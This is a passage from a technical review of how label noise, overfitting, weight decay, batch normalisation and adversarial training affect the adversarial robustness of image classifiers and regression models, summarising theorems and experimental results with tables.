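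The CIFAR-10 result weakens the overfitting explanation. A network trained on the original labels is easy to fool, and Sanyal and colleagues showed that some of those labels are wrong. But if fitting wrong labels on 9% of the images barely changes robustness, the original errors probably account for little of that vulnerability.

### Large weights where the data hardly vary

Linear regression shows in more detail how fitted noise can be harmless on clean inputs but harmful under attack. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and true weight 1, and another 100,000 features are irrelevant and have variance 0.00001 each. There are 1,000 training examples, with label noise of variance 0.1. Many weight vectors fit these data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

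This solution uses the irrelevant features to fit the noise. On a new input their contributions mostly cancel, so the squared error, measured against the noise-free answer, is only about 0.001. But the squared length of the weight vector is about 101, compared with 1 for the true weights. A perturbation of L2 norm 0.1 in the direction of the weights can therefore raise the squared error to about 1. With the true weights, a perturbation of the same size would cause a squared error of at most 0.01.

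In general, fitting the noise adds about nσ²/T to the squared length of the weights, where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and T is the total variance of the features that absorb it. The less these features vary, the longer the weights must be. This is the regression version of boundary tilting, since fitting the noise pushes the weights into directions in which the data hardly vary.

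Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, as n increases, the clean error of the unpenalised solution can go to zero while its adversarial error under any fixed L2 budget goes to infinity. They assume known conditions for benign overfitting, which require a long tail of low-variance directions to absorb the noise. They also assume enough noise for nσ²/T to keep growing. Without noise, the adversarial error cannot grow without limit, because the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one and is never longer. Hao and Zhang extended the result to two-layer networks so wide that training barely moves their weights, since such networks behave like models that are linear in their parameters.

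A ridge penalty does not always solve the problem. Under additional conditions, Hao and Zhang proved that, for every λ,

(clean error with λ) / (clean error without a penalty) + (error under attack) / ε²

goes to infinity, for true weights of fixed length. No single penalty can therefore keep the error under attack bounded and also match the rate at which the unpenalised solution's clean error falls. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it compares rates. A penalised model could have ten times the clean error of the unpenalised one, or a thousand times, and still be very accurate.

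The additional conditions require the variances of the features and their true weights to fall off slowly, so that the directions that carry signal are not clearly separated from those that absorb noise. In the example above they are clearly separated, and regularisation works very well. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.009 cuts the error under attack from about 1 to about 0.02, and the clean error from about 0.0011 to 0.0002. This is what Tanay and Griffin's "proper level of regularisation" should look like, but Hao and Zhang's theorem describes problems where no such level exists.

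### A penalty that helps without noise

Even when the labels contain no noise, the unpenalised solution need not be the most robust. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* considers linear regression on independent Gaussian features of equal variance, with more dimensions than examples. The attacker may use only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged. Let the true weight vector have length 1, let a be the error of the fitted weights along its direction, and let b be the length of whatever weights remain in other directions. The clean error is a² + b². Under attack it becomes

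a² + (1 + ε²)b² + εb√(8(a² + b²)/π)

The attacker can exploit only the spurious weights, b. Raising the penalty λ reduces b faster than it increases a. Clean error is lowest with no penalty, but the penalty that minimises error under attack is above zero and grows with the number of dimensions per example.

With eight dimensions per example and ε = 0.4, the unpenalised solution has an error of 0.875 on clean inputs and 1.09 under attack. An infinitely strong penalty gives a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1 in both cases. Under attack, an infinitely strong penalty is therefore better than none. The spurious weights depend on which inputs happened to be in the training set, so this is a kind of overfitting. But there are no wrong labels to fit, and adding a penalty would only raise the clean error.

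The same work reports that flipping a moderate share of the training labels reduced robust error in linear classifiers trained adversarially, without a penalty, on 1,000 examples with 8,000 dimensions. With that many flips, no linear classifier could fit every training label under attack, so training no longer ended at the maximum-margin solution that a vanishing penalty approaches. A well-chosen ridge penalty reduced robust error even more.

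### What exact fitting costs any regression method

These regression results concern particular solutions, so another way of interpolating might do better. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived the lowest error that any method can guarantee if its fitted function must pass within δ of every training label. They assume a smooth true function, Gaussian noise in the labels, and inputs spread over a d-dimensional cube with no empty regions.

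Two parts of the error affect every method: the attack moves the input to a place where the true function has a different value, and the data are limited. The requirement to fit the labels adds a third part, which is the average over inputs x of

E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

Here ξᵢ is the noise in label i, the maximum is over training examples within the attack radius r of x, and negative values count as zero. The noisiest label within that radius therefore determines the added error.

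If the fit is loose, with δ above a certain multiple of √(log n), the third part is negligible. For an exact or nearly exact fit, the third part depends on nrᵈ, which is roughly the number of training examples within reach. When this number is small, the third part is proportional to it. Once the number is 1 or more, the error no longer goes to zero as data accumulate. If the number grows beyond a multiple of log n, the error increases without limit, and a model that always predicts zero would eventually do better. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

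In one of their simulations, inputs range from −2 to 2, the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the attacker can move an input by 0.1. When the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples, the loss under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for an ordinary smoothing method but rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for an interpolating version of it. The theory accounts for the interpolating version's losses almost exactly. The attacker can reach about 4 training examples in the smaller set and 15 in the larger, and the largest of 4 squared noise terms averages about 1.2, while the largest of 15 averages about 2.2.

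Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 examples. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass over the data, its clean error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled. The error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes and the clean error after about 30, so the best time to stop training was earlier for robustness than for accuracy.

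They conclude that no network that nearly interpolates noisy data can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. But the robustness it must lose may be smaller in higher dimensions, where there is more room between examples. In the car experiment, the damage was less pronounced with all seven available predictors. For 50,000 photographs with 3,072 pixel values each and a radius of 8/255, nrᵈ is zero to more than 3,000 decimal places. The theorem assumes that examples fill the cube evenly, which photographs do not, so this figure is not an estimate of the actual loss of robustness. But it does mean that the theorem, although it matters for two variables, cannot explain why image classifiers are vulnerable.

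### The law of robustness

In another line of theory, the harm depends on the size of the model. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that causes it, so a small L limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. According to Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which *Does Order Matter* summarises, a model that fits n noisy labels needs on the order of nd parameters to keep L bounded, where d is the number of input dimensions. Without that bound, about n parameters are usually enough. The law assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, as Gaussian inputs do. For MNIST, nd is about 47 million.

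If the law applies, a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, and making it larger may help, contrary to the classical advice to avoid overfitting with a smaller model. But having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as evidence against the hope that benign overfitting in large models brings robustness. Their linear model is a poor test of the law, since it has only one parameter per input dimension. Their two-layer networks are a better test, because the conditions of the two-layer theorem give them many more than nd parameters. Even so, gradient descent arrives at a solution whose error under attack diverges.

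Wu and colleagues extended the law to any bounded distribution of inputs, but with a weaker bound, in which L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 224 in two dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions.

*Does Order Matter* connects the law to the gap between robust error on the training data and on new data. For squared loss, label noise of variance σ² and perturbations up to ρ, it proves that this gap is at least

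σ² − (√(clean training error) + Lρ)²

A model that fits its data exactly, with L = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, therefore has a gap of at least 0.09. The attack contributes nothing to this bound, which is already 0.1 at ρ = 0 because the labels of new examples are also noisy and no model can predict that noise. The result shows that smooth interpolation of noisy data leaves a robust gap, but not that attacks widen it. The paper also finds that the n^(1/d) bound on L keeps its order when the analysis covers the robust losses of all functions with a given L, but also depends on ρ when the analysis is restricted to functions with small losses.

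### Benign overfitting under attack

Some models fit their training data even under attack and remain robust on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their data, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise at right angles to the signals. If the signal is strong enough for the number of examples, and the perturbation budget τ for each patch is small enough compared with the length of the signal, ‖μ‖, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero. The robust test error is then at most

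exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If this bound is 10⁻⁸ without an attack, a budget half as long as the signal raises it to 10⁻². For budgets near the upper end of the permitted range, the attention mechanism hardly learns anything and the network behaves like a linear model.

The labels in this problem are always correct, so the result does not conflict with the theorems on label noise. The network can overfit random patches, but these contain no misleading information about the class. Chen and colleagues, for linear classifiers, and Wang and colleagues, for two-layer networks, had also proved that overfitting is benign under adversarial training with moderate perturbations. Hao and Zhang point out that the result for linear classifiers holds when the noise level is low, which fits their own finding that the amount of noise determines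 the outcome.

### Vulnerability with no noise to fit

Fitting noise is enough to cause vulnerability in the settings of these theorems, but vulnerability can also occur without it. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* describes a regression problem with m weak features, each equal to the target y divided by √m, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√m. A model that sums the features and divides by √m has an expected squared error of 1/m, which is close to the best possible. An L∞ attacker with budget ε can shift its output by ε√m. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the clean error is 0.0001, and the attack shifts the output by 1, which is one standard deviation of y. Overfitting can't explain this, because the weights come from the true distribution and not from a training sample. The attack changes each feature by as much as a real change of 1 in y would,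 so any accurate model of these features would be vulnerable to it.

In other cases, the vulnerability comes from the choice of model. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem without label noise in which the inputs lie in small discs centred on the points of a grid. A straight line can separate the two classes, but every line that does so passes close to some of the data. An adversary with a large enough perturbation budget can therefore always make the linear classifier misclassify some inputs, however many examples it was trained on. A rule based on whether the coordinates of the nearest grid point sum to an odd or an even number also fits the data, and it makes no errors under larger perturbations.

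Sanyal and colleagues think that something similar happens in real networks. They write that networks are much more vulnerable than fitted noise alone would make them, and that removing wrong labels is not enough to make them robust. In one experiment, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and summed its scores within each of the dataset's broader categories. At every budget tested, it had a lower robust error on these categories than a network trained on them directly. Both networks trained on the same images, and the detailed labels gave the first one more to fit, so its advantage is unlikely to come from less overfitting.

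## Experiments that vary weight decay in neural networks trained on clean data

In small neural networks, stronger weight decay can make successful adversarial perturbations larger, as it does in linear classifiers. In a standard residual network, increasing weight decay cut the clean error by more than half but hardly changed the network's resistance to an attacker who could query it. Part of the difference probably comes from batch normalisation, a common type of layer that largely stops weight decay from controlling the size of a network's scores.

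### Smaller scores, same boundary

Halving every weight in a four-layer ReLU network without biases divides all its scores by 16. An image of a cat that scored 10 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" then scores 0.625 and 0.125, so "cat" still ranks first. As in a linear classifier, the decision boundary does not move, so weight decay can help only by changing what the network learns.

It can do so through the loss. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "cat" a probability of 99.97% before the halving and 62% after. The loss on this image rises from 0.0003 to 0.47, so the image now influences training even though the network already classifies it correctly. For this reason, Tanay and Griffin describe strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training in networks as well as linear classifiers.

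The analogy holds only within the region around each image where a ReLU network is linear, so the real boundary can be much closer than the distance estimated from the gradient at the image.

The size of a network's output scores can also distort a comparison between weak and strong decay. Under weak decay, probabilities may be so close to 1 that the gradients used by an attack are almost zero, which makes the network look safer than it is. But if an attack must produce a confident wrong answer to count as a success, strong decay has an unfair advantage, because it makes the network less confident in all its answers.

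### Batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer normalises a unit's values over a batch of training images by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If the weights that feed the unit are halved, the mean and standard deviation halve too, so the layer's output stays the same. Weight decay on those weights therefore leaves the scores and the scale of the loss unchanged.

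When a layer is followed by normalisation, the normalised output doesn't depend on the length of the layer's weights, so weight decay changes the learning speed instead. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, and each training step then changes them four times as much relative to their length. Weight decay can still shrink the network's scores through the learned scales and through layers without normalisation, which usually include the last.

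Batch normalisation also makes networks more vulnerable. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same convolutional networks with and without it. On SVHN, batch normalisation raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer network from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut its accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of about 4/255 from 27% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget about half as large, clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.7% while accuracy under PGD fell from 53% to 36%.

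The CIFAR-10 result fits poorly with the overfitting explanation. Batch normalisation narrowed the gap between clean training and test accuracy by 1.1 points, but the less overfitted network was much easier to fool. Overfitting may still contribute to vulnerability, but the size of this gap was a poor predictor of which network was harder to fool.

The same pattern appeared in pretrained networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. At each of four depths, batch normalisation lowered top-five accuracy under PGD, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest scores, by 9 to 11 percentage points. To check for gradient masking, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues tested adversarial examples made on one network against another. Examples made on a network without batch normalisation fooled normalised networks more often than the reverse. If gradient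 masking alone had explained the unnormalised networks' robustness, examples made on other networks should have fooled them easily.

The reason batch normalisation does this is less clear. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues argue that normalising each batch discards information about how far apart the inputs are. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the effect to the layer's estimates of the mean and variance, which adversarial images shift.

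### Weight decay with and without batch normalisation

The same work includes a direct test of weight decay on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 and 84 pixels a side. The networks had two hidden ReLU layers, and some had batch normalisation in one of those layers. The attack was an iterative gradient method similar to PGD, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 standard deviations of the pixel values, or roughly 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

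| Image width | Batch normalisation | Weight decay λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | 0 | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| 56 | No | 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 56 | Yes | 0 | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 | Yes | 0.01 | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | No | 0 | 98.3% | 47.6% |
| 84 | No | 0.0225 | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| 84 | Yes | 0 | 98.3% | 6.1% |
| 84 | Yes | 0.0225 | 93.3% | 65.1% |

Weight decay improved robustness greatly in all four comparisons, including those with batch normalisation, where the remaining layers could still shrink the scores. These comparisons are the clearest evidence that the linear result carries over to at least some non-linear networks when the perturbations are fairly faint.

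This result is much weaker evidence that overfitting caused the vulnerability. Clean accuracy fell every time, and without batch normalisation the clean error rose from 1.8% to 2.4% on the smaller images and from 1.7% to 3.0% on the larger ones. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues had chosen the penalties for a linear model, to offset the effect of image size. A smaller penalty might have given some of the robustness without the loss of accuracy, but we can't tell because they tested only one positive value of λ for each size.

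Gradient masking probably does not explain gains this large. Weight decay also improved accuracy on images with random noise, a test that uses no gradients. And if confident predictions had weakened the attack, the networks without weight decay would have appeared more robust than they were.

### Maxout and LeNet

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first test of this kind, on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. According to Tanay and Griffin, an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 was too large for MNIST and left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but "conferred no regularization benefit".

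Later researchers often took this as a reason to dismiss weight decay, although the evidence is weak. Galloway and colleagues point out that it consists of a single figure from one trial, and that the penalty applied only to the first layer of a network whose depth and architecture are unreported. It is also unclear whether adversarial training was used at the same time. The 5% figure is a clean training error, which shows that the network underfitted but doesn't measure how easily it could be fooled. Because the penalty was L1, the result is little evidence about L2 weight decay.

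Tanay and Griffin trained two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, one with a weight decay of 0.0001 and the other with 0.1, keeping all other settings the same. The version with the higher weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other, and its training and test errors ended up about equal.

They then took one image of each digit and changed it by gradient ascent until the network classified it as the next digit. For a fair comparison, they first rescaled each network's scores to give a median confidence of 0.95 on the test set, then required the same median confidence in the wrong answers. The strongly regularised network needed perturbations with a larger L2 length, and these looked more meaningful to a person and less like noise than the other network's.

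This experiment fits the overfitting claim best of all the network experiments, because the required perturbation grew as the clean gap closed and test error fell. It is also very small, with two values of λ and ten images. The attack reached its target on both networks, so masking did not make it fail. Gradient ascent may still have taken an indirect path on one of them, which would overstate the smallest perturbation needed. The more legible changes make this less likely, since an indirect path would probably produce changes closer to noise.

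### A four-layer network on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues tried colour photographs next. Their network had four layers, about 185,000 parameters and no batch normalisation or biases. They trained one version with an L2 coefficient of 0.001 and another without weight decay. Under PGD, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy for budgets below 16/255, and the largest gain was 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255 the version without weight decay did better, though by then accuracy was only about 15%.

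However, both versions appear to have trained on images perturbed by PGD after the first 50 passes over the data, so the result shows what weight decay adds to adversarial training. The effect of weight decay on a network trained only on clean data could be smaller or larger.

Weight decay raised accuracy by a similar amount across perturbation budgets below 16/255, but did not slow its decline as the budget grew. A general improvement in classification could produce this increase even if the images that each network classified correctly were no further from its decision boundary.

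Two observations count against gradient masking. On the network with weight decay, PGD did little more damage than FGSM, which suggests that the loss was nearly linear around the images and gave the attack a reliable direction. Accuracy also fell to chance when the perturbation budget was large enough, whereas masking can make a network appear accurate even under perturbations that should destroy any image. Galloway and colleagues also ran a test that uses no gradients, in which they swapped pixel values at random, and weight decay improved accuracy at every proportion of swapped pixels.

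Galloway and colleagues argued, based on experiments with small networks and small images, that most adversarial examples seen in practice are of type 2, and so due to overfitting. Tanay and Griffin were more cautious in 2018. In their experience, weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear. They thought this limitation might be superficial, and suggested paying more attention to the scale of the scores during training. But they also thought strong non-linearity might be a fundamental obstacle, since weight decay acts like adversarial training only as far as a linear approximation holds.

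They also argued that modern deep networks seem to be under-regularised, because these networks are overconfident, can fit random labels and are vulnerable to small linear attacks. The last of these is the vulnerability that the argument is meant to explain, so only the first two observations are independent of the question.

### Transferred and query-based attacks on a residual network

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) reports the most detailed recent sweep of weight decay. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 with 18 values of weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01. They then attacked 1,000 test images in two ways, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on ten other networks and tries them on the target. In the query-based attack, the attacker changes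 square patches of the image at random and uses the target's output scores to decide which changes to keep, for up to 500 queries.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | Accuracy under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.00004 | 93% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.0005 (default) | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
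| 0.004 | 91% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Clean error fell from 12% to 5% between the weakest weight decay and the default, but accuracy under the query-based attack hardly changed. That accuracy varied between 23% and 34% without a steady trend across all settings up to 0.004, then fell when the strongest penalties made the network underfit. If overfitting were the main source of vulnerability, robustness should have improved somewhat as clean error fell. This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments against extending the overfitting claim to deep networks. It also agrees with the mechanism, because most of this network's layers have batch normalisation, so weight decay cannot shrink their outputs.

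The query-based attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort its results, but the attack is fairly weak. In tests by Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, a wide residual network with batch normalisation kept only 15% accuracy under PGD with about a quarter of the 8/255 budget used here. Accuracy after 500 queries partly measures how hard adversarial examples are to find, and 8/255 is probably far above the smallest adversarial perturbation for most images. If stronger weight decay had doubled that perturbation from a very low level, this sweep might not have shown it.

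Weak regularisation appears to help against the transferred attack, which is the opposite of what the linear theory predicts. But a network can resist this attack even when images lie close to its decision boundary. With a weight decay of 0.000004, 41% of images survived the transferred attack and only 26% survived the query-based one. The attacker's networks used default settings, so a target with different settings may resist the transferred attack simply because it is less like them.

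Zimmer and Karame attribute the difference to smoothness, arguing that a smoother loss makes the target harder to attack through queries but easier to attack with examples from other smooth networks. They support the second claim with an upper bound on the probability of transfer. Making the target less smooth raises this bound if nothing else changes, so the bound falls only if the two networks' gradients also become dissimilar enough to compensate. When they lowered the learning rate, the typical similarity between gradients fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, which makes their explanation plausible, although the bound does not establish it.

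Stronger weight decay did improve resistance to a query-based attack when each network had less data. Zimmer and Karame divided the training images among seven networks and averaged their outputs. Raising weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.004 increased accuracy under attack from 34% to 48%, and clean accuracy from 74% to 89%. A network with a seventh of the data has more opportunity to overfit, so this result fits the overfitting explanation better than the single-network result does. However, much of the gain reflects better classification in general, since accuracy under attack rose only from about 46% to 54% of clean accuracy.

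The ImageNet experiments varied only the learning rate. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under the query-based attack from 12% to 34%, and clean accuracy from 47% to 69%. Other training settings can therefore matter at least as much as weight decay.

### Penalties on sensitivity to the input

Weight decay controls a network's sensitivity to its input only loosely. A layer can stretch a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, called the spectral norm, and ReLU units never stretch one. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants, so multiplying the spectral norms gives an upper limit for the whole network.

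Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared singular values of each weight matrix. A 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 therefore gets the same penalty as one with a single singular value of 10 and 99 zeros, since the sum is 100 for both. The first matrix never stretches a perturbation, but the second can make one ten times as long. Three layers of the second kind could stretch a perturbation a thousandfold if each layer's output lined up with the direction that the next layer stretches.

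A spectral penalty acts directly on the largest singular value. Some other methods penalise the gradient with respect to the input at each training image, and others force the weight matrices to be orthogonal, which fixes their spectral norms at 1. If a two-class network's score s(x) has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation with an L2 length below |s(x)|/L can change the network's answer. This guarantee does not depend on any attack, so gradient masking cannot produce a false one. A gradient penalty provides no such guarantee, because it acts only at the training images.

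Galloway and colleagues caution that a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself show that a network is robust. Dividing a network's outputs by 16 divides both s(x) and L by 16, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. A Lipschitz penalty, like weight decay, therefore helps only if it changes what the network learns. They also note that Cissé and colleagues, who had developed one such method, tested it only with weak single-step attacks, which gradient masking can defeat.

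Even a successful sensitivity penalty would not be evidence for the overfitting claim, because it acts on memorised noise and useful patterns alike.

The initial weights matter too, according to Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They mainly studied graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network of connections, and an attacker who alters the nodes' features or the connections themselves. Their upper bound on the damage contains, for each layer, the factor

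2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W∗‖

where W₀ is the layer's initial weights, W∗ the weights that training approaches and t the number of passes over the data. Larger initial weights and longer training both raise the bound. After 100 passes, 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰, so in this form the bound says nothing useful about a real network, though a sharper version grows more slowly when the learning rate is small. The experiments are better evidence. Some initialisations improved robustness by up to 50% over others without reducing clean performance, so the explicit penalty is not the only way in which the size of the weights can matter.

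### What weight decay does in modern training

Weight decay may also affect networks by changing how they train. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature with respect to the weights. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it hovers around 2/η. In their experiments on a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, weight decay slowed this rise, and in convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations that followed. In fully connected networks, strong enough weight decay made sharpness settle well below 2/η, for example at about 80 instead of 100, without harming test loss.

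Weight decay might affect robustness by changing how flat the loss is in the weights, because Zimmer and Karame found that training settings which made the loss flatter in the weights also made it smoother in the input. They found this by varying the learning rate, so it may not hold equally for weight decay. Any robustness gained this way could come from the course training takes, even if the network memorised just as much noise.

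The optimiser also determines what weight decay restricts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the decoupled form now common in large models, which shrinks the weights separately from the optimiser's own update. With optimisers other than plain gradient descent, this may not be equivalent to an L2 penalty. Their analysis suggests that with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, decoupled decay keeps every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. With Muon, a newer one, it limits each weight matrix's spectral norm to 1/λ, which is closer to a sensitivity penalty. This limit is loose, though. If λ is 0.1, each layer can stretch a perturbation tenfold, and ten layers could stretch it by a factor of ten billion.

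Chen, Li and colleagues also varied λ in language models with 338 million parameters, trained on web text. Validation loss was lowest at a particular λ for each optimiser. They trained each model on roughly 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), following a standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. That is a small part of the collection they used, so the models probably saw little text more than once and had little opportunity to memorise it. Weight decay can therefore improve a model that has hardly overfitted. However, validation loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, so the λ that minimises it may not be the best against an attacker.

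## Regularisation and overfitting in adversarially trained networks

Overfitting does more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and early stopping prevents it better than stronger weight decay does. Still, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 can add six percentage points of accuracy under attack without changing clean accuracy.

Combining adversarial training with weight decay means choosing the weights w that minimise

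E[ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where δ is any perturbation within the budget. In a linear classifier the attack shifts examples towards the boundary and the penalty rescales the loss, so one need not make the other redundant. The experiments below use an L∞ budget of about 8/255, or eight brightness steps per pixel, except where noted.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust test error fell to its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network kept getting better at classifying attacked training images. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it gave no reason to stop training early.

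Robust test error rose with continued training on every dataset tested. It went from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, further training of a published model raised its error from 62.7% at best to an average of 85.5%, with large swings. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves but did not stop the rise, and their lowest errors were higher.

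Doubling the network's width lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so using a smaller network, the classical remedy for overfitting, would have made things worse. Training for too long and having too many parameters are both supposed to cause overfitting, but only training for too long did harm here.

### Early stopping against weight penalties

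Early stopping keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used a smaller, 18-layer residual network. The version they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%. They then tried other remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting, and trained to the end.

| Remedy | Robust test error at the end | Lowest during training |
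|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% (selected version) | 46.7% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hides a patch of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the L2 penalty. An appendix table gives the final error as 51.4%, but the same row gives a difference of 8.8 points from the lowest error, which matches a final error of 55.2% instead. The main table gives that difference as 55.2, which is a misprint. The paper also reports the best λ as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking, since even 51.4% is well above the error with early stopping.

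With early stopping, the best L2 penalty lowered robust error by only 0.3 percentage points, from 46.7% to 46.4%. The standard training recipe already included a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment shows that a much stronger penalty can't replace early stopping, but not how weight decay compares with none.

The strongest penalties eliminated robust overfitting by preventing the networks from fitting the training data. The networks then performed equally well on attacked training and test images, but their robust test error was higher than with a moderate penalty.

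Early stopping also changed how researchers should interpret earlier progress. The reported robust error of TRADES was 43.4%, which looked like a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on early stopping, and that the error rose to 50.6% if training continued. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same attack, had a robust error of 42.3%.

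### How much of the error is overfitting?

Robust test error splits into two parts:

robust test error = robust training error + robust gap

If overfitting means doing worse on new images than on training images, it can account for at most the gap between a network's test and training error under attack. The CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* classified every training image correctly even under attack, so the gap was its entire robust test error of 53%, and overfitting could account for all of it.

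Closing the gap between robust training error and robust test error does not always lower the test error. In the most strongly penalised networks that Rice and colleagues trained, the gap was about zero, but robust test error was higher because robust training error had risen. At every network width they tested, the version with the lowest robust test error also fitted the attacked training images less well than the final version did. Accepting more training error in exchange for a smaller gap therefore reduced test error, but only up to a point.

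Reducing overfitting removed only part of the error. Stopping the wide network's training at the best moment removed 8.2 of the 51.4 points of error, or about a sixth. Extra data lowered the smaller network's best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%, so some of the error that remains after early stopping also comes from having too few training images. These experiments don't show whether the remaining error would fall with still more data or has another cause.

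### Small changes in weight decay

Researchers had used three different values of weight decay in published adversarial training methods, mostly without paying much attention to the choice. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the three values by training the same 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with each. It tested the trained networks with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to defeat by gradient masking.

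| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5.8 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A network twice as wide gave almost the same result. With TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added between two and four points. The same increase added a little over one point with two faster forms of adversarial training.

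This is the reverse of what Zimmer and Karame found for ordinary training, where weight decay cut clean error by more than half but barely affected resistance to a query-based attack. It is also the best evidence so far that weight decay can make a large modern network more robust without reducing accuracy. But these networks were trained on attacks, so the result doesn't show that weight decay would do the same without that training.

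Stronger weight decay improves robustness partly by reducing overfitting. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but its robust accuracy began to decline sooner. However, Pang and colleagues compared each network at its best point, which leaves out most of that decline. They also tried cutting the learning rate before overfitting set in, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. In plots of the region around test images, its decision boundary was further away in the direction of the attack. Since these networks use batch normalisation, some of the benefit may come from weight decay's effect on the speed of learning.

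The best weight decay also depends on the network's design. When Pang and colleagues replaced ReLU with certain other activation functions, they had to reduce weight decay to 0.00005 because 0.0005 gave much worse results.

In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report an even more sensitive case. Their network, DS-Net, combines four kinds of building block and learns how much to rely on each. Its accuracy under PGD was 48.3% with a weight decay of 0.0003, 49.7% with 0.0004, 54.1% with 0.0005, 52.7% with 0.0006 and 49.7% with 0.0007. Clean accuracy also peaked at 0.0005, but varied by only three points.

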